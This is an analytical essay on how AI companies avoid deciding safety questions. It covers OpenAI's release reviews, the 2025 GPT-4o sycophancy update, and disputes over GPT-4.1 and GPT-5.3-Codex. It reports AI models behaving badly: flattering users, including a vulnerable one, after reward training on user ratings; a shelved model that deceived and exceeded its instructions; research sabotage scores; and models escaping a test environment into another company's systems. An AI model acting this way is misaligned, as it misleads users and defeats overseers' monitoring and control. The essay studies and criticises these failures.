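| Who held the concern? | Activists, and before them probably many residents | Nobody had thought of the danger, or people knew of it and were content |
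| Which body could have decided it? | The city government | That body considered the concern and rejected or postponed it |
| What kept it away? | U.S. Steel's reputation and silence, and perhaps the party organisation | People dropped the concern because new facts had answered it |
| What happened by default? | Pollution continued without a local ordinance | The outcome could not occur until someone had settled that very question |
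| Did a comparable organisation decide it openly? | Yes, East Chicago in 1949 | Similar organisations without the supposed obstacle never took up the question either |

The best evidence of a concern dates from before the outcome. Bachrach and Baratz doubted that direct questioning would achieve much, since people may be unaware of a nondecision or want to conceal it. After a harmful release, employees may also remember their doubts as stronger than they were. A message or test note from the week before launch is therefore better evidence than an interview a year later. If the only evidence is that outsiders think the company should have worried, the case is at most an oversight. Lukes would still hold a drug company responsible for a danger it could have discovered, which may be the right view of blame but doesn't make the case a nondecision.

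Which body a concern reaches matters, because a concern can reach one part of a company and never reach another. An engineer who mentions a danger to a colleague on another team, for example, hasn't yet raised it with anyone who can act on it.

It is usually hardest to establish what kept the question from being decided. Little (2010), in *Lukes on power*, objected that Lukes said very little about the social mechanisms that give people power, and an account of an AI company that blamed "the culture" would have the same weakness. A better account would identify a specific mechanism, such as a rule that exempted the model from review, a form with no place for the concern, or the treatment of an earlier objector that discouraged others. There may also be more than one cause, and Lukes points out that when two causes are each sufficient, neither makes the difference alone. If a model was exempt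 from review and its engineers were also afraid to speak, removing the exemption might have changed nothing, but the exemption would still be part of the explanation.

The question about defaults needs care when the outcome is a public launch, because somebody always decides to launch. The suspected nondecision concerns a narrower question, such as whether to accept a particular danger. Launching can settle that question in practice even if nobody has answered it.

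Frontier AI developers are hard to compare because there are few of them and they differ in many ways. A case that lacks only a comparison may still be convincing, but a better comparison may be the same company before and after it changes a rule, as with the budget votes before and after Oregon introduced its safety net. Lukes similarly suggested watching how people behave once the pressure on them relaxes, as it did for the Czechs in 1968. If a company creates a new review step and its staff promptly bring it old worries, they probably had those worries all along. If nobody brings any, the earlier silence may have been real agreement, or staff may not yet trust the new step.

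## OpenAI, 2022 to 2023: who decides whether a release needs review

Evidence about what a company never discussed is usually private, but a trial in Oakland, California, made some of it public in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers used testimony from former insiders to argue that Altman could not be trusted. Some of that testimony concerned three episodes in 2022 and 2023 in which Altman or Microsoft allegedly bypassed, or tried to bypass, a body that oversaw OpenAI's releases.

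This section involves two boards. The board of directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI ("the directors") could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Microsoft created the Deployment Safety Board ("the safety board") to review potentially risky models before release, according to Local News Matters (2026).

### The verdict

The court did not settle what happened in any of the three episodes. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that on May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the limitation period of two to three years had expired. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, so neither had to decide whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* reported that the judge had earlier told the lawyers this was "not a trial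 on the safety of AI". Musk said he would appeal.

The remaining evidence is testimony, which witnesses gave under oath but no court has confirmed. The main depositions date from 2025, according to the news site Sources, so the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier or more. Some of them had also fallen out with Altman. The lawyers' statements count for less. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed people he believed Altman had lied to, the judge reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

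### ChatGPT and the directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board a year earlier, testified that the directors learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), which quotes her, notes that she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But Toner had said much the same on a podcast two years before the trial, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the two women's accounts agree that the board was not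 told beforehand.

Somebody at OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, so the launch was not a nondecision. But the directors couldn't ask about a launch they hadn't heard of, so only the company's managers could have raised it with them beforehand. By saying nothing, the managers in effect decided that the directors would have no part in it.

Other business did reach the directors. Zilis voted to approve a 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. She also recalled a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They disclosed the interest and did not vote on the deal. It seems that large contracts routinely went to the directors and new products did not, which would be a fairly ordinary division of labour. Even Musk's expert on nonprofits, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, testified that a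 board oversees an organisation's staff and does not manage it, according to Piedmont Exedra. But he also said that the safety of AI was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a chief executive must give directors complete and reliable information. On that view, not sending new products to the board would be harmless at a software company, but at OpenAI it kept the directors away from safety questions they were there to oversee.

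It is doubtful that this amounts to a nondecision. The directors complained that nobody had told them. Toner testified that they were not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The case for a nondecision would be stronger if a director or an employee had wanted the board to consider a particular danger before the launch. Without that, there may have been no latent issue about the product, because the board had no chance to form one.

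### Microsoft's test in India

In the second episode, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is consistent with Toner's testimony that she learned Microsoft had released a version of the model that the safety board had not approved.

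One account calls this a test and the other a release, and the label could determine whether a review applies. A company might reasonably think that a trial in one country is not yet a release. Microsoft's label probably made little difference to the people in India who used the model.

OpenAI and Microsoft ran the safety board jointly, so either could have brought the test to it, though Microsoft was in the best position to do so. Microsoft went ahead with the test, and nobody is known to have ruled it exempt. If the rules required approval and Microsoft never asked for it, the episode was a breach or an oversight, because Microsoft didn't follow an existing procedure for raising the question. That procedure may have been unclear at the time. Toner recalled that the board's methods became "less slapdash" over the years, which suggests they were fairly careless earlier.

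Once Microsoft had skipped the review, the directors had their own decision to make about whether to respond, for instance by asking Microsoft for firmer terms. If Altman knew about the test and didn't tell them, he also kept them from considering a response, at least until Toner found out.

The directors also depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors have little reason to raise something they believe the reviewers have approved, so a mistaken report of approval can prevent discussion as effectively as saying nothing.

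### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The third episode is the most disputed. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a Verge report reposted by the website techyes (2026).

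The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI released it in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, another former director, did name the model, and testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department to say it needed no review. According to a Business Insider report, reposted as sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she placed the launch in India, which probably confuses this episode with Microsoft's test.

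Accounts differ on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without a review and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. But AI Directory reports that Murati, having found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Both could be true if the review came after the release, or if Murati had a different model in mind. Murati was closer to the events than Toner, who knew what had reached the directors, but only AI Directory, a secondary source, reports that Murati sent the model for review. Molo asked Schizer, his own side's expert, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, but his opinion is not evidence that the conduct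 took place.

If Murati's account is right, she was the person who could ask whether the release needed review, and she asked Kwon. It is less clear that anyone had decided this before she asked. By her account, Altman's statement substituted for a legal opinion that the lawyers had not given. Toner said the directors worried more broadly that Altman "was inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted.

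Altman denied being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" between them. A misunderstanding is possible in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, since an executive in a hurry might take a lawyer's tentative remark for a clearance. Murati's testimony is better evidence that the statement was wrong than that Altman knew it was.

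Some other evidence also helps his side. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and in 2023 she wanted him to stay as chief executive. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that the directors had dismissed him over a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher who testified for Musk, conceded that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after these episodes.

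The classification of the third episode depends on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release, which is disputed. If it did, someone nearly kept a question from the board. If it did not, the board never considered the model's safety for decision, which makes the episode a nondecision in the 1963 sense. If Altman knew that his statement was false, the episode would also be an example of the covert control that Debnam wanted to distinguish from general bias.

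### Why a ruling on scope can matter more than a vote

Suppose three of the five members of a review board think a model needs another month of tests. An executive on the board who wants to launch now will lose the vote three to two. If she can instead rule that the model is outside the board's scope, she doesn't need to persuade any of her colleagues, however many would have voted against her.

Her ruling sets the default. A model that is in scope stays unreleased until the reviewers approve it, while one that is out of scope launches on the planned date unless somebody stops it. In the testing committee example, the proposer who wanted 2 weeks got them without a vote when 2 weeks was already the default. That committee could not choose its default, but a person who rules on scope can choose it for each model.

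A ruling that a model needs no review is also easier to defend than a claim that it is safe. An executive can base the ruling on a reading of the rules alone, while a safety claim needs test results, which other people can question. If she attributes that reading to the lawyers, most engineers will accept it, because they don't expect to understand a rule better than a lawyer does. People then stop discussing whether the model is dangerous, even though no one has answered the question.

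Someone has to decide which releases need review, because a board that reviewed every small fix would have little time for anything else. GPT-4 Turbo was a version of a model that OpenAI had already released, so someone could have argued in good faith that the earlier review covered it. The problem is leaving the decision to someone who wants the launch, particularly if the reviewers are never told about it. Murati's call to Kwon shows how weak such a decision can prove when someone checks it. It also shows that finding this out can depend on one person choosing to check and being senior enough to get an answer from the general counsel.

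The directors could dismiss the chief executive, which was a much stronger power than any seat on the safety board could give them. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman, citing among other things his lack of candour and his resistance to their oversight. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By the next Tuesday Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and two other directors were leaving the board. Even if the dismissal had lasted, it would have been an extreme response to one unreviewed model. The directors also had no reliable way to learn which releases they should be asking him about.

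### Who can bring a case now

OpenAI has since set up other bodies. In May 2024 its new board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful AI, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive on releases. Toner said in her deposition that she still worried about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board.

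The written rules on which releases need review are now better than what Murati described. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so the reviewers have a say in what they review. Under these rules, an executive cannot settle the question by citing the lawyers.

But the group can rule only on cases that somebody brings to it. These usually come from the safety staff who run the tests, which works if they recognise that a model might be covered. A product manager who is sure that an update is minor won't see it as an unclear case to refer. The chief executive can also decide without the group's advice. The board can reverse only the decisions it knows about, so it depends on the same flow of information that, by Toner's account, failed in 2022 and 2023. The process can stop a launch, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI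 chose in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, so many people might notice a problem. Whether they feel free to report one is in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several AI safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, some cases will never reach the Safety Advisory Group, even if its rules on scope are well written.

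## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a known concern that could not block a launch

A company can also let staff raise doubts freely but give those doubts little weight in its process. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the new version behaved oddly. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

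AI researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. It can be funny, as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the *New York Times* investigation that reported this exchange, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Sycophancy can also be dangerous. ChatGPT told a user who had reportedly stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

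OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, attributes the problem partly to training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

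### Four checks, one of which could block

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on a new version before launching it. It described only the safety evaluations as launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result in them could by itself stop a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Launch-blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Not described as such |
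| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked to it | "Felt" slightly off to some testers | No |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes |
| A/B tests | Whether a small group of users liked the new version | Good | Not described as such |

OpenAI's safety evaluations were starting to cover deception and hallucination (a model's invention of facts), but the company used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It had no deployment test for sycophancy.

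### The decision to launch

By OpenAI's account, its managers had to choose whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it, which the company later called "the wrong call". The launch was therefore a decision, and a bad one. The software developer Simon Willison commented on OpenAI's account in a post with the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). He praised the company for its detail but thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results override the spot checks.

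The order of the checks may have affected the result, as in the flying club, though there is no sign that anyone arranged it for that purpose. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They tried these on some users, who preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, judged HH only after that test, and found that it flattered people and tried to keep them talking too much. If the team had tried the whole handful first, it might have ruled out HH and left users to choose among the others. The team also had less power than Oregon's voters, who could reject a budget.

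In the rollback, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had weighed these gains against the sycophancy, so keeping a milder form of the problem was not a nondecision either.

### A concern without a test

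A separate question is why sycophancy was not grounds for stopping a launch. The five questions drawn from the Gary case help separate what OpenAI decided from what it may never have considered.

There is good evidence that people inside OpenAI were concerned about sycophancy before the update. OpenAI says it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. In March, Altman forwarded puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and asked colleagues to look into them.

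Accounts differ on whether anyone raised sycophancy about HH. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, though some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. If the people who approved the launch knew about the team's discussion, they knowingly accepted the risk for this update. If they heard only that the model felt off, they never had to decide whether its sycophancy was acceptable.

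It is unclear who those people were. In July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed the approval process and who was accountable for it among its open questions. OpenAI's account does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, which the company ran with Microsoft. The person who approved the update may also have had no say over which tests could block a launch, so two different people or bodies may have been able to act.

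The most specific obstacle was the list of tests that could block a launch. These dealt mainly with deliberate misuse, whereas sycophancy can hurt someone who has asked for nothing harmful. Commercial pressure probably helped keep sycophancy off the list. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success, and flattery can raise that rate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but this probably made little difference because the framework covered severe harms, not a chatbot's personality.

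By default, an update that scored well on other tests launched no matter how sycophantic it was. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022 and researchers had put test sets online. The comparison with Anthropic is weaker than the one with East Chicago's ordinance, because it shows that another company measured sycophancy, not that it would have held back a model over the result.

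OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests before the launch, which is some evidence against a nondecision. If a manager considered adding the tests to the launch process and chose to wait, that was a negative decision. OpenAI has described no such choice, saying only that the research had not "yet" become part of deployment. A nondecision about the status of sycophancy is more likely, but an internal planning document could show otherwise.

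### What OpenAI promised, and what it published later

OpenAI's main promise was to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch, and would hold back a model because of qualitative signals even if A/B tests looked good. Someone would then have to respond to unease like the testers'. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

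OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, included a sycophancy test. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model that replaced it scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the test resembled that score, the model may have learned to score well on the test while its behavior improved less outside it, though the results with real users suggest that much of the improvement was real.

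Later cards are less informative about sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The next month OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included both subjects in the review before deployment, but had no section on sycophancy. The card for ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no such section either. As a result, outsiders can't follow the score from one model to the next. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company may still run the test without publishing the result.

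The meaning of "blocking" is also unclear for the newer tests. Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance, and OpenAI released them while it investigated further. A slight decline may be well within an acceptable range, but OpenAI did not publish the range. The sections on behaviour in these cards also do not name anyone who approved the results, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI is giving the explicit approval it promised.

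The August 2026 release was a harder case. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's responses violated OpenAI's policies, three times the previous default model's 3.3%. OpenAI reported that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

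Good results from users had again outweighed a warning. The evidence was better this time, because OpenAI had counted bad responses instead of asking whether people liked the model. But in the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI had cautioned that such counts have wide margins of error, since the responses are rare and the A/B tests small. Such a test could easily miss an increase. Still, OpenAI had measured the danger and published a reason for going ahead, which it had not done for sycophancy in April 2025.

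Some behaviour can now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before broader use inside the company. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of both staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

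In 2025 OpenAI mostly tracked concerns such as deception without blocking launches over them, so this is a real change. It is weaker evidence about how the company handles sycophancy. A model that exceeds its instructions can damage a customer's systems, and the customer will complain, but many users like a model that flatters them, so a company has less commercial reason to hold that model back.

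### Lawsuits over emotional harm

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had taken his own life in April, filed one of them in August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* notes that OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. The company had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

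He died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the withdrawn version played no part in his case. The lawsuits are better evidence of a wider problem with GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept available to some users until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that when the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. The courts will have to decide whether sycophancy caused any of these harms.

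### Behaviour that nobody listed

OpenAI's defenders could reply that no checklist can foresee everything a model might do. OpenAI itself says that its tests "won't catch everything" and that public use reveals problems its staff miss. The April update partly supports this, since changes that looked harmless separately did harm in combination. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also warns that a model with no failures on its tests of obeying restrictions may still ignore restrictions elsewhere.

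But that reply only works if OpenAI had failed to foresee sycophancy, and OpenAI had foreseen it. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, tested an earlier model's answers on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts around 2020 and found some of them disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Monitoring after release, the usual alternative to testing beforehand, can miss problems that nobody is looking for, just as a checklist can. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because users complained publicly, but people who believed what the chatbot told them had less reason to complain. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

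A checklist can also catch problems nobody predicted if it requires someone to investigate a tester's unexplained doubt before launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals would do this if the company kept it. Launches would be delayed whenever the testers were wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often testers have thought an update felt off when it was fine.

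## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex: how labels and wording settle which duties apply

A test can stop a launch only if the company's rules require the model to pass it. Many of these rules apply only to some releases, depending on a label such as "frontier" or on how a sentence is interpreted, and the company that wants to release the model usually decides how to interpret it. Three releases by Google and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 led to disputes over whether such rules applied, though in one case the exemption was probably reasonable.

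### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free. It was arguably the most capable model any company had released, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. Google published nothing about safety tests that day. On April 3, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental".

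The label affected when outsiders could read Google's test results. It didn't restrict who could use the model or mean that Google had skipped testing. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

Google published the card on April 16, 22 days after the release. That day it also began offering Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes as essentially the same model, so the card accompanied a new label more than a new product. The card was eight pages long and had only a brief section on safety tests, TIME reported. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". On April 28 Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them.

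Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of breaking them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. But the lawmakers were complaining mainly about publication, and wanted Google to set a timeline for its future reports. PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of one commitment, which suggests that Google had no clear deadline to miss.

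Google chose to publish later, so this was a negative decision rather than a nondecision, but it still limited what other people could raise. For three weeks, researchers and officials could ask where the report was but could not question results they had not seen. A short, dated summary of the pre-release tests, which Google had already finished, would have stayed accurate however much the model changed afterwards, though Google could fairly argue that a full report would soon be out of date.

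### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said outperformed some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. OpenAI did not publish a system card with the launch. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

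The word "frontier" mattered because OpenAI had tied its duties to it. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the next day, it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The revised framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. On launch day, however, OpenAI was still working under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In its statement to TechCrunch, the company did not say who had classified GPT-4.1.

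OpenAI slightly overstated its past record when it made this promise. It listed deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, among the releases for which it had already done what it was now promising. Less than a week earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI published the card for deep research weeks after releasing the tool.

There is a good case for exempting GPT-4.1. Later the same week, OpenAI launched two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported in their system card that its Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached the High threshold in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If those models fell short, GPT-4.1 very probably did too, and OpenAI would have learned little from a full review.

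Critics could point out that OpenAI counts GPT-4o among its frontier releases and advertised GPT-4.1 as a substantial improvement on it, with human graders preferring GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time. A model can beat last year's frontier model and still be well behind this year's, so this isn't a contradiction, but it does show that the label depends on the date and on the comparison someone chooses.

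A stronger objection is that system cards also cover ordinary safety problems, such as how easily users can talk a model out of its rules. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to such attempts, behind both o3 and the small model GPT-4o-mini. It scored much higher, 0.96, on attempts that people had written. Software developers choosing a model in April would have wanted both numbers. Willison noted that some had been trying GPT-4.1 for two weeks before the launch, under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models.

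The label was thus a good reason to skip a new review of catastrophic risks, but a poor one for publishing no safety results. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a fuller review and was prevented from getting one because of the label, so the case for calling this a nondecision is weak.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the phrase "in conjunction with"

OpenAI published a system card on time for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on February 5, 2026, but the card's contents led to a dispute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. It met the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests. In the test that simulates attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was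 dangerous enough to count as High, but treated it as such because it could not rule this out.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI, among other things, to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. These safeguards protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while they use it. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. By then California law required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group was also alleging that OpenAI had broken the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

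OpenAI had defended itself in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The phrase does appear in the framework, but in the table's column on risks. According to that column, a model able to bypass monitoring could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The column on safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading makes sense if each safeguard is meant to address a particular risk, since a model without autonomy would not pose this one. A second table also supports this reading, because it mentions a report on misalignment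 safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models that are already High in some category.

A third table in OpenAI's framework counts against that reading. It lists arguments that staff can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that staff were supposed to argue a model's lack of autonomy inside the review, where the Safety Advisory Group could reject the argument, but OpenAI used it as a reason why no review was needed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". On balance, the critics' reading is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

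#### Two standards of proof

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked such autonomy. One outside result supports that conclusion. The model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested its ability to plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

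Other findings in the card suggest the opposite. OpenAI described the model's performance on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored its ability to sabotage AI research when told to at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model, but found low rates of covert deception.

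OpenAI therefore handled two uncertain questions differently. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a dangerous cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked the autonomy capability even though it had no good test for it. The second default meant that the stricter duty did not apply unless somebody found evidence that it should. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the table.

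OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment. If it had read the requirement as applying, it would probably have had to strengthen the monitoring or restrict its own engineers' use of the model.

Somebody at OpenAI did consider the model's autonomy, so that question was not a nondecision. But under the company's reading of the framework, nobody had to decide whether OpenAI's existing safeguards were good enough for heavy internal use. The framework has no clear rule about who settles disputes over what it requires. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model, but this model was plainly covered. Outsiders could complain once they had read the system card, but by then the model had been released. California's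 attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

### What happened when OpenAI read a requirement as met

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

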